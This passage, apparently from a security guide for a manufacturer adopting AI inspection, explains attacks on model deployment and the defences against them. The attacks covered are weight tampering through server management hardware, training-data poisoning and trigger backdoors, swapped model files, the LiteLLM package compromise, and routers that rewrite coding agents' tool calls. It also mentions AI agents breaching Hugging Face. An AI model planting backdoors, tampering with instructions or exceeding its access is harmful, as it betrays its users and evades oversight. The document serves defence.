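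A rival would also need to get onto the right machine, which is difficult when a large supplier spreads requests over thousands of them, and then alter the right bits. Lin and colleagues cite work on ordinary processors in which flipping a single bit planted a backdoor in a neural network, so selective damage is possible in principle. But the attacker would have to know which weight to change and where it sits in memory, so bribing one of the operator's staff looks easier.

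### Changing weights through the management hardware

Data centre staff usually restart and repair servers remotely, using a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside each server. The controller works even when the server is off, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Many AI servers also contain a data processing unit, a chip that handles network traffic and other supporting tasks. Depending on its settings, this chip can read and write the server's memory directly.

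In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker with access to this hardware could change a model's weights while it was running. CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, described two of the results. One altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other case, the model advised a user who asked about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and nothing alerted the user.

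For the manufacturer, this is more worrying than a model that suddenly gets everything wrong, because a fluent wrong answer about chest pain or a bracket looks normal. CNN did not report whether the altered models still answered other questions well. Ordinary monitoring might catch the change if their other answers also got worse. Otherwise, a rival could use the same approach to make the manufacturer's model more likely to accept one kind of crack.

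The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach the data processing unit or the management controller, and certain protections have to be off. That rules out most outsiders and leaves the operator's own staff and anyone who has already broken in. But breaking in may not be very hard. Another researcher, HD Moore, disclosed several flaws in management controllers in the summer of 2026, and attackers have already exploited at least one earlier flaw. An Eclypsium employee argued on the company's podcast that somebody who can reach one controller from an administrator's computer can probably reach all of them, and attack a thousand as easily as one.

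Nvidia, which made the platform in the demonstration, replied that the "hypothetical scenarios" contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect depends on how operators configure and use them. The two positions are compatible, because the attack fails if the settings are right, but the manufacturer cannot see whether they are.

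Eclypsium sells a service that scans AI servers for tampering, so it benefits when operators worry about tampering. Nobody has reported a real victim of the attack, but two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attack fundamentally the same as other attacks that reach memory directly. The method is therefore old, but Eclypsium showed what it can do to a model's answers.

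### A software flaw that let tenants out

Attackers can sometimes use a software flaw, rather than an unusual hardware attack, to get from one tenant's compartment to another's. *NVIDIAScape*, a July 2025 report by the security company Wiz, describes such a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. A container is a package of software that an operator can run beside other customers' packages on one machine. Wiz found that a malicious container, defined in a file of only three lines, could break out and take full control of the host machine.

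On a machine that several customers shared, the intruder could then have stolen or altered the other customers' data and models. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments contained the vulnerable software. Wiz sells cloud security, so it too has a commercial interest in high estimates, but Nvidia confirmed the flaw, rated its severity 9.0 out of 10 and issued a fix.

Wiz recommended that operators never rely on containers alone to separate customers, and that they add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine for each customer. Railway had no such barrier between customers whose builds shared a virtual machine.

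A flaw of this kind is probably more likely to affect the manufacturer than Rowhammer, because it takes less preparation and works on any brand of memory. It is also easier to fix, since an operator can install an update within hours, whereas a card with weak memory stays weak until somebody replaces it.

### Where to run the model

The manufacturer, or the supplier on its behalf, has four main options: share a machine with other tenants, rent a whole machine, buy its own, or use a protected enclave. An enclave is an area of memory that the hardware closes off from all other software on the machine, including the operator's. Enclaves usually run on rented machines, so the manufacturer can combine one with either of the first two options.

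| Option | Who could still change the model in memory | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared machine | Other tenants, if a partition fails; the operator's staff; anyone who gets into the management network | Safety depends on settings that the customer can't see |
| Dedicated machine | The operator's staff; anyone who gets into the management network; harmful software that the customer or supplier installs | Higher cost |
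| Own hardware | The firm's own staff; anyone who breaks into its network | The firm has to do all the security work, and most closed models are unavailable |
| Enclave with attestation | Somebody who can physically tamper with the machine or exploits a flaw in the chip | The customer has to know what the enclave should contain |

Moving from a shared machine to a dedicated one removes the other tenants, and therefore most of the danger from Rowhammer and broken partitions. It does not block Eclypsium's route, and it costs more. The Next Web argues that separating tenants goes against the business model of smaller cloud companies, which sell shared GPU time by the hour.

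A manufacturer that owns its servers controls their management network, but this is an improvement only if it looks after the network better than a cloud company would. A factory with two IT staff may not, because they would have to check the error correction and the IOMMU, update the management controllers and keep the servers off the office network. For such a firm, a dedicated machine from a careful operator may well be safer than a neglected server of its own.

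### How attestation works

An enclave is of little use if the customer has to take the operator's word that it exists. Attestation is meant to solve this by having the hardware sign a statement about what it is running. The details vary by chipmaker, but the usual procedure is as follows.

1. The chipmaker gives each processor a secret key and issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
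2. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that would change if even one bit of the software changed.
3. The customer sends a random number that nobody has used before, so that the operator can't reply with an old statement.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the fingerprint, the customer's number, the versions of its internal software, certain security settings and usually a public key that belongs to the enclave. A GPU with the same feature signs a separate statement about itself.
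5. The customer checks the signatures against the chipmakers' certificates, confirms that the chipmakers have not withdrawn them, and compares the fingerprints with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the customer encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read it, which also keeps a router from reading the data on the way.

A valid statement is good evidence that a genuine chip, with known settings, started a particular piece of software. It would stop an operator from secretly loading different software into the enclave. It should also block Eclypsium's route into main memory, because the processor does not let management hardware read or change the enclave's contents in usable form.

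The check is less informative about the model, because the fingerprint covers the weights only if the enclave's software measures them as it loads them. Otherwise, the manufacturer knows which program is answering but not which model the program has loaded. If the expected values for step 5 come from the supplier, and the supplier keeps its software secret, a match shows only that the supplier is running what it claims to run. A match would be more informative if an outside auditor had examined that software and its fingerprint.

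Attestation also describes the enclave only at the time of measurement, so it does not reveal a bit that flips in a weight an hour later. A model that an attacker poisoned during training still passes, because the fingerprint identifies the weights but does not show whether they were corrupted before measurement. Attestation does not prevent the operator from turning the machine off.

### When the attacker can touch the machine

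Enclaves are weaker against somebody who can open the server. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a device built for less than $1,000 and placed between a processor and its memory could defeat enclaves on current Intel and AMD server chips. The memory was encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, so the researchers could recover the secret keys used for attestation by watching for repetitions. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that passes the customer's checks. The researchers also used forged statements to undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's GPUs. Weeks earlier, another team had presented Battering RAM, an attack that used a device costing about $50 to break enclaves on machines with an older type of memory.

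Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their enclaves prevent physical attacks. This is accurate. Protecting memory against someone with a probe would make it slower or more expensive, and the protection they do claim suits a customer that mainly fears fellow tenants and remote hackers. Data centres also restrict physical access with guards, cameras and locked cages.

Enclaves are often sold as a way to use a cloud without trusting its operator, but the operator always has physical access to the machines. The exclusion of physical attacks therefore matters most when the operator is a competitor or belongs to one, as when Anthropic rents machines from the owner of xAI. An enclave there would still protect against a curious administrator using only software, but not against an owner willing to modify the servers.

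Another problem with the chipmakers' reply is that an attacker may not need to reach the machine that the manufacturer uses. It could buy a genuine server, extract the key at leisure, and use it to sign false statements for another machine under its control. It would still have to divert the manufacturer's requests to that machine, which a dishonest router or supplier could do. A customer that checks only for a genuine chip would accept the forgery. A customer that also checks whether the chip is on a list of machines in a known data centre would be harder to fool, though somebody would have to keep that list accurate. The chipmaker can withdraw a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

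### Questions for the operator

If the manufacturer has no contract with the machine's owner, it should ask its supplier these questions and request the operator's answers in writing.

- Does anybody else run programs on the same machine or the same GPU? A good answer states whether the customer gets a whole machine, a whole card or a share of one, and commits the operator to that arrangement. It also covers any code that the supplier's own AI agents run there. "We isolate our tenants" is too vague, because Railway could have said the same.

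- Which GPUs do you use, and is error correction on? The answer should name the exact models and include a recent record from the machines themselves. If they are among the four cards that GPUThor affected, the operator should explain why it still uses them and who shares them.

- How do you know that the IOMMU is working? Somebody should have tested it on the running machines, and should test it again after each change to their settings. A purchase specification shows only that the feature exists.

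- What do you do when memory errors rise? A good operator has a threshold, a person who receives the alert, and a rule for taking the machine out of service. It reloads the weights from the signed file before using the machine again, tells affected customers when the errors occurred, and does not rely only on the card's own counter.

- How often do you reload or check the weights in memory? Reloading them, say, every night limits how long a stray or malicious flip can affect inspections. It does not help if the attacker controls the host, so the answer should include a way of checking the host as well.

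- Who can reach the management controllers and data processing units? They should be on a separate network that only a few named people can use, with logs that those people cannot edit. The operator should also be able to give the date of the last update and to say whether it has fixed the flaws that HD Moore disclosed.

- Can you provide attestation, and what does it cover? The best answer includes the processor, the GPU, the serving software and the weights, and identifies someone other than the operator who can vouch for the expected fingerprints. The operator should also say how a customer can tell that the chip is in the building where it is supposed to be.

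- Who can open the servers, and who owns the company that employs them? The operator should keep records of physical access and inspect machines for added devices after repairs. It should promise to tell customers before ownership changes, because a rival of the manufacturer or of the model's developer could buy the building along with everything in it.

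## Checking models, training data and software from outside

Securing a machine does not stop it from running a corrupted model. Before the aircraft-parts manufacturer accepts a model, it therefore has to consider the training data, the weights file, and the software that connects the model to the factory, all of which other people made. An attacker could have tampered with any of them months before the first inspection report arrived.

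### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

An attacker can plant documents in which a rare phrase always comes before nonsense. A model trained on them can learn to write nonsense after the phrase, because this helps it predict those documents. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase, so the rest of the training data does little to correct this behavior.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) examined one such backdoor in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agencies. Other researchers had poisoned the human ratings used to fine-tune a version of Meta's Llama 2. The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the word "CalatheaOrnata" was added to the end. A tester who didn't know the word would have seen only the refusal. At the manufacturer, the trigger might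 be a phrase that one metal supplier uses in its reports, and the hidden behaviour might be to clear the part.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data. Researchers used to measure poison this way, which made large models look safer because 0.1% of a larger dataset is far more text for an attacker to plant. The paper was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

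The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then a few hundred random tokens. The researchers then gave the finished models 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the output was by its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens that seem equally plausible at each step. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant the text was visibly garbled.

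The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them in minutes. But the experiment does not show how many documents it would take to make a model misjudge one kind of crack in a bracket and write a sensible explanation for it. Gibberish is a simpler behaviour to teach. The largest model in the experiment is also small by current standards, so Banerjee and Aarne are extrapolating when they take the result to suggest that a few samples could poison a model of any size.

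Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. When they planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three of four kinds of poison survived later training when the poison made up 0.1% of the data. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived at 0.001%, about six times the share of poisoned data used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model.

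### Poison that passes a filter

The manufacturer can't inspect the data behind a model it buys, and most developers of open models don't publish theirs. The manufacturer does control the data for its own fine-tuning. Suppose it fine-tunes a model on 20,000 old inspection reports, each labelled "clear" or "check again" by an outside contractor. A rival can corrupt that data by bribing somebody at the contractor, without planting anything on the public web.

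A small number of examples can poison fine-tuning data too. Souly and colleagues trained an open Llama model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack on the Llama model needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The model still did well on standard benchmarks, so a routine quality test would not have exposed the change.

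Filters catch crude poison, such as random characters or the same odd phrase in hundreds of files, but more careful poison can look like ordinary data. Reese and colleagues' review covers attacks on a fine-tuning method in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple filters for unusual data failed to stop it. According to Souly and colleagues, Wassim Bouaziz and others taught a model a secret response to a particular prompt although neither the prompt nor the response appeared anywhere in the training data, so searching the data for suspicious phrases could not reveal the trigger.

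Checking a random sample by hand is better, provided the reviewer compares each label with the actual part or its photographs, not just with the text. If 250 of the 20,000 reports have false labels, a review of 200 reports has about an 8% chance of missing all of them. With the same 250 among 100,000 reports, that chance rises to 61%. The manufacturer should also record who supplied and labelled each report, so that if one label is found to be false it can remove everything from the same person.

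### Swapped model files

An attacker who can replace the finished model doesn't need to influence its training. Reese and colleagues describe an early attack in which researchers who had a model but not its training data generated substitute data and used it to train a backdoor into the model. They could then have passed the altered model off as the original. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, or hide the backdoor in the code that defines how the weights work together.

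The attacker then has to get the altered copy to the manufacturer. They might upload it under a name that differs from the real one by a hyphen, or break into a site that distributes models, such as Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

The manufacturer can detect such a swap with a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that attestation uses. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The manufacturer computes the hash of its download and compares it with the one the developer published. It should get the published hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls that page can replace both the file and the hash.

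A digital signature makes this easier. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can still swap the file but can't sign the new one without the secret key. The manufacturer only needs to be sure it has the right public key, which it can use for every later version.

Neither check shows whether the model was clean to begin with. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a signature on a document assures that the named party signed it and that nobody has modified it since. A signature on a model gives the same assurance. A developer that had unknowingly trained on poisoned documents would sign the result in good faith, and a dishonest employee could alter the weights shortly before the signing. The checks also miss later changes to the model in memory.

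### What TrojAI learned about finding backdoors

A poisoned model can carry a valid signature, so someone has to examine the model itself. TrojAI worked on ways to do this from 2020. The American standards institute NIST and other testers built collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and competing teams wrote programs to tell them apart. The tests began with image recognition and later added text, simulated robots, malware detectors and, by 2024, large language models.

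One approach, weight analysis, is to check the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had similar clean models to compare them with. In large models the backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out.

The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the misbehaviour. If the model recognises road signs, for example, the program searches for a small patch that would make it read any sign as a speed limit. If such a patch exists for one kind of sign and not for the others, somebody may have planted it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful method in the competition, though it needs much more computing.

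This method is hard to apply to the kind of model that the manufacturer uses. An image can be changed in tiny steps, so the program can move towards the trigger one small improvement at a time. Words don't allow such small steps, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases. The trigger may also be a topic or something about the conversation so far, rather than a phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

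The researchers did find a trace in the poisoned Llama 2 model. Internal scores that measure how much each word affects the others indicated that the model's answer drew heavily on the trigger word. But the researchers already knew the word, and punctuation and formatting markers also scored highly, so a high score alone would not have led them to it.

A positive result is also hard to interpret. Models learn false shortcuts from innocent data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers call them "natural" trojans. The manufacturer's model might learn that reports from its best factory never describe a serious crack, because few of the old ones did. A scanner might flag this even though nobody had attacked the model. The manufacturer would still want to fix it, since the model could miss a cracked part from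 that factory, but could not be sure the fix would work. Nobody has found a reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

A supplier's claim to have scanned a large language model for backdoors should carry little weight unless the supplier can say which kinds of backdoor it planted to test the scan and how many of the planted backdoors the scan found.

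### The LiteLLM compromise

The danger is easier to document for software. LiteLLM is a free program that connects a firm's software to models from many suppliers, and a firm can use it to run its own router. Many programmers install it from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, straight to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, bypassing the project's normal release process. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both contained a program that searched the machine for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The public source code on GitHub remained clean, so checking only the source would not have revealed the malicious program.

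LiteLLM's developers checked their releases with Trivy, a security scanner, and they believe that a compromise of Trivy exposed the credentials for publishing on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March, through JavaScript packages and a tool from the security company Checkmarx, to LiteLLM. On 27 March it reached Telnyx, another Python package. Attackers can use credentials stolen from one project's developers to break into the next project, and a security tool is a useful first target because developers give it so much access.

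The company FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. According to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and the owner's account closed the discussion.

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malware was available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, more than half of which passed before anybody reported the problem. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. It counted over 119,000 downloads of the malware in that time. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or some 258,000 times over the same period, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations simply fetch the newest version. The number of affected firms was probably far smaller, since automated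 systems download the same package repeatedly.

The attackers wanted credentials, as at Railway. LiteLLM does not report that they changed any model's answers, but malicious code in the manufacturer's router could have changed "check again" to "clear" for chosen parts.

### Fixed versions and internal copies

LiteLLM's official ready-made package for running a router was unaffected because its developers had fixed the version of every component it uses. An installation that specifies version 1.82.6 gets that version even when a malicious 1.82.7 is available, whereas one that names only "LiteLLM" gets the newest version.

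PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages install. Including them matters because another tool, such as a framework for building AI agents, may have installed LiteLLM for some victims. The installer uses the hashes to reject a file that somebody has altered without changing its version number. The hashes don't protect a firm that makes its lock file during an attack, because the lock file would record the malicious version's hash and the installer would keep accepting that version.

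A waiting period covers much of that gap. If the manufacturer refuses any release less than three days old, other people have time to find the malware. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within three hours and Telnyx within four, so the rule would have kept out both. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so somebody at the factory should be able to let those through early. The rule works only against malware that somebody notices quickly, and a subtle change that cleared one kind of bracket might go unnoticed for months.

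The manufacturer can also keep an internal copy of each approved package and model file on its own server, and allow its machines to install only from there. This keeps the factory running if the original is removed, as the bad LiteLLM versions were within hours. The copy must not update automatically, or it will import the next malicious release.

After the attack, LiteLLM's developers compared their earlier releases with the public source code and published the hashes of those that matched. They now also sign the ready-made packages, and advise users to fetch the public key from a fixed point in the project's history, because any change to that point would change its hash. A buyer can ask any software supplier for a similar comparison and signature.

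### A bill of materials for AI

When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, every firm that used AI had to find out whether it had the package, and in which version. A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components that makes this a quick search. In May 2026 the G7 group published the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems. Besides ordinary software, it covers:

- the models, with their version, producer, hash and any earlier model they derive from;
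- the datasets, with their origin, hash and the people or tools that labelled them;
- the flow of data through the system, including outside services that it calls;
- the hardware and supporting software, security measures and performance figures.

The entry on data flow may be the most useful to the manufacturer, because it could reveal a router or a second model supplier that nobody had mentioned. The entry on earlier models would show whether a backdoor found in one model might affect another built on it.

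The guidance is voluntary, and the G7 group says that a list is not enough by itself and that somebody has to connect it to tools that track known flaws. If whoever writes the list has no access to the model file, the guidance tells them to enter the hash as "unknown". A software firm that builds an inspection tool on a closed model could therefore follow every instruction and still be unable to identify the model, which is what the manufacturer most needs to know. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises firms that buy software to request such lists, including for AI software and software supplied as an online service.

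### An acceptance procedure for the manufacturer

The manufacturer can combine these checks into a fixed procedure that it completes before a model processes its first real report and repeats for every new version. Several steps require the model file, so the customer cannot do them if the model is closed and served only over a network.

| Step | What it can catch | With a closed model served over a network |
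|---|---|---|
| Obtain a bill of materials and store it where staff can search it | Components with known problems; suppliers nobody mentioned | Possible, but the model's hash will usually be missing |
| Check the model file's hash and signature, with a public key from a separate source | A swapped or damaged file | Impossible |
| Scan the weights and search for triggers | Some backdoors, mostly in small models | Impossible |
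| Ask where the developer's training data came from | Obviously careless sourcing | The developer may describe it, but the customer can't verify the answer |
| Compare a random sample of the firm's own fine-tuning data with the actual parts | False labels, if there are enough of them | Possible, though the customer can't inspect the model that results |
| Install software from a lock file, after a waiting period | Altered packages and new malicious releases | Possible for the firm's own software, impossible for the supplier's |
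| Run reports on parts with known defects and keep the answers | General weakness and constant bias | Possible, but the supplier may change the model the next day |
| Store the approved files and allow the machines to load nothing else | A later swap | Impossible for the model |

The manufacturer should decide in advance how to respond to each kind of failed check. If a hash or signature doesn't match, it should reject the file, even if the supplier has a plausible explanation and the project is late. The most likely cause is a damaged download, and a fresh copy from the developer will show whether that was the problem. If a backdoor scanner gives a warning, the manufacturer should investigate before rejecting the model, because the scanner may have found a shortcut the model learned in normal training. If the manufacturer finds a false label in the fine-tuning data, it should check everything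 else from the same source before training starts.

With a closed model, the supplier or an outside auditor would have to carry out the steps that the manufacturer can't. An auditor could examine the model file, confirm its hash and report what the scans found. But the manufacturer couldn't tell from the audit whether the supplier's endpoint was serving that same file.

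## Securing the services that sit between customer and model

A router can change a model's answer before it reaches the manufacturer, even if the endpoint serves exactly the file that an auditor examined. The router doesn't need to break encryption, because the manufacturer's encrypted connection ends at the router and a new one begins there. The manufacturer's staff set this up when they entered the router's address in their settings, and the router has to decrypt each report to identify the model they requested. Stricter checks of the router's identity don't help, because they only confirm that the manufacturer has reached the router it chose.

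A request may also pass through several routers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that customers typically configure only the first and cannot see the rest. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a summary of research on routers, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a larger dealer, which uses the router OpenRouter to reach the company that runs the model. Each intermediary can read and rewrite the exchange, and an honest one cannot tell that another has altered it.

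### From a cheaper model to a false command

A dishonest router operator can substitute a cheaper model, alter an answer, or alter an instruction that the customer's software will carry out. Many models can issue such instructions, known as tool calls, to run a command, install a package or edit a file, and the software often executes them without human approval.

A cheaper model or a false answer does harm only when the manufacturer acts on the answer. A false command is the most dangerous of these abuses because it gives the router's operator whatever powers the software has. The operator could copy files and keys, or change a program so that the harm continues after the manufacturer stops using the router.

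The inspection model only has to return "clear" or "check again", so the manufacturer can avoid this weakness there by writing its software to reject anything else. But the manufacturer's programmers may use a coding agent through the same router, and a false command run on one of their computers could alter the software that sorts the parts.

The programmers might not notice. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a test router that changed only the part of an answer that a coding agent acts on, then had the same model reword the explanation to match. Public tests mostly check whether a program works, so code with a security weakness can pass them. On bug fixes for Django, a popular framework for building websites, the altered code passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test in 69% of cases. In a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7%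 of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness.

### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for such tampering in publicly available routers. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, carried out every instruction that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They counted a router as malicious only if it had rewritten an instruction to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

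Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones hid it. One behaved properly for the first 50 requests, and the other tampered only when the agent was working without human approval on a project in one of two programming languages. A customer who tested either router with 40 simple questions would have found nothing wrong. The sample may have included more such routers, with triggers that the tests never set off.

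The researchers also sent decoy credentials through the routers. Somebody later used the Amazon cloud credentials that had passed through 17 of the routers, and an 18th router took less than $50 in cryptocurrency from a decoy wallet. All 18 were free. Because routers can form chains, the thief was not necessarily the operator whose address the researchers had used. The manufacturer can limit this risk by keeping passwords and keys out of anything it sends to a model.

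An honest operator can unknowingly expose users to attack. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured routers as decoys, and other people sent traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 coding sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the decoys could have run commands on the users' machines.

### What coding agents and resale services did

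In July 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* examined what happens after a router alters an instruction. The researchers inserted 400 different harmful instructions into each of three programming tasks and tested four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The agents blocked none of them in any of the tested modes, including some meant to be cautious. Claude Code's planning mode, for instance, tells the model not to change anything, but this doesn't stop a command that didn't come from the model. Some agents have a built-in AI reviewer, but its verdicts passed through the same router, which could alter them too.

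The researchers then added defences to Claude Code. A list of permitted web addresses and software packages stopped 31 to 44% of the harmful instructions, and a separate AI reviewer, contacted without going through the router, stopped 39 to 64%. Both also blocked many legitimate actions. In Liu and colleagues' artificial tests, a similar list had stopped every harmful instruction unless the attacker knew about the list, in which case it stopped none. Such a list also cannot catch harmful instructions that involve no outside address or package, such as adding a bug to a file, and the July experiment included some of these.

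The finding that unaided agents failed completely applies only to agents that act on their own. The researchers did not test modes in which a person approves each step, and they ran each combination of task and instruction only once per setting.

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They put the same questions to each router and to the models' suppliers, and flagged a router if the accuracy of its answers differed noticeably. They flagged seven of the ten routers that charged less than the supplier, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. Nor does a flag prove that the router used a cheaper model, because hidden instructions or different settings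 can also change accuracy. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six of the nine routers again and two others for the first time.

Three routers also reported more than 4,400 input tokens for a question that the supplier's own service reported as 36. They had either added long instructions of their own, which could change how a model judges an inspection report, or inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the three and found that it had charged for the extra tokens.

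Wu and colleagues found no harmful additions in 3,332 responses to requests for code and installation advice. Four routers returned tool calls although the requests had forbidden them, but none did so in the second round. The lack of harmful additions is consistent with the earlier study. If 9 in 428 routers tamper with instructions, a random group of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. The researchers also sent separate requests without credentials and ran no commands, so they might have missed a router that tampers only when an agent is running unsupervised.

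### Do these findings apply to enterprise gateways?

A manufacturer of aircraft parts would probably sign a contract with an established company or run a router, which firms often call a gateway, on its own servers, rather than buy access from a stranger on Taobao. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) lists OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare and Portkey as common choices. Neither study of routers measured this part of the market, because Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services, and Wu and colleagues left out those that require enterprise registration.

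These tampering rates therefore don't apply to established companies. They are uncertain even for cheap paid routers. If the 28 routers had been a random sample, finding one malicious router would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. A company with a reputation, a contract and large customers has much more to lose from swapping models to save a few cents, so tampering is probably less common among such companies.

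Luo and colleagues point out that even an honestly run router has the ability to tamper, because of its position between customer and model. A contract may deter the management of the company that runs the router, but it gives less protection against a bribed employee or an intruder in the company's systems.

A gateway on the manufacturer's own servers can also have software flaws. On 1 October 2026 a public database of security flaws in Python software added eleven entries for LiteLLM, the program that attackers had compromised in March. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes one of these flaws, which let any authorised user make the gateway send its secret supplier keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM's developers had released a fix in August, but each firm that runs its own gateway has to install it.

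### Four ways to protect the route

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with the supplier | All tampering by outside routers | Tampering by the supplier or its cloud operator | No automatic switch to another supplier; sometimes a higher price | Yes, except where the supplier doesn't sell |
| Answers signed by the supplier | Changes to the signed parts of an answer | Theft of secrets; a dishonest supplier; blocked answers | Almost no delay, but the supplier has to build it | No major supplier offered it in April 2026 |
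| Router sealed in attested hardware | Reading and rewriting by the router's operator | A dishonest supplier; physical attacks; blocked answers | A few milliseconds per request, and an audit of the code | Some sealed gateways exist; the designs described below are prototypes |
| Human approval of consequential actions | Harmful instructions that a person recognises | Subtle changes; theft of secrets; cheaper models | Staff time and delay | Yes, in many coding agents |

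A direct contract is the obvious choice for the inspection model. The manufacturer uses one model for one task, so it gains little from a router that offers hundreds. It would mainly lose the router's automatic fallback when a supplier fails. It could replace that with a second direct contract and a simple switch in its own software, though it would have to test both models.

If the supplier signed its model's answers, a customer could keep its router without trusting it to pass them on unchanged. Liu and colleagues compare the idea to the signatures that mail servers add to emails. The supplier would sign the model's name, the instruction and its details, together with a random number the customer had sent with the request. Without that number, a router could attach a genuine signed "clear" from one part's report to another's.

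Luo and colleagues built a system that puts the parts of an answer that software acts on into a standard form and signs only those. Signing the whole message would cause false alarms, because legitimate routers often convert answers from one format to another. A small program on the customer's computer checks the signature before any software acts on the answer. It also expects a signature on every route that has one, so a router cannot avoid the check by removing the signature. In their tests on a widely used open-source router, the system rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, which is less than two milliseconds for a ten-second answer. The manufacturer would need to receive each verdict in one of the signed fields, since a router could still alter a verdict in the surrounding prose.

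The slowdown from supplier signatures is no obstacle, but customers cannot add these signatures themselves. Wu and colleagues reported in November that the ordinary router services they tested did not support them. A large customer could ask for signatures when negotiating a contract.

Sealed routers avoid this dependence on the supplier. In the design by Xie and colleagues, only the code that carries the text runs inside an enclave, while accounts and billing stay outside. The customer's software checks the enclave's attestation before sending anything. The permitted destinations are part of the attested code, so the operator cannot divert a request elsewhere. The design added about six milliseconds per request and blocked several kinds of tampering and theft, all of which succeeded against an ordinary router.

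Somebody still has to read the attested code to check that it does nothing malicious, so Xie and colleagues kept theirs to 851 lines. When they planted ten faults in it, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, and an attacker might need only one missed fault. According to the paper, existing sealed gateways are harder to audit because they put more code in the enclave. They also let customers verify the enclave only after sending their text.

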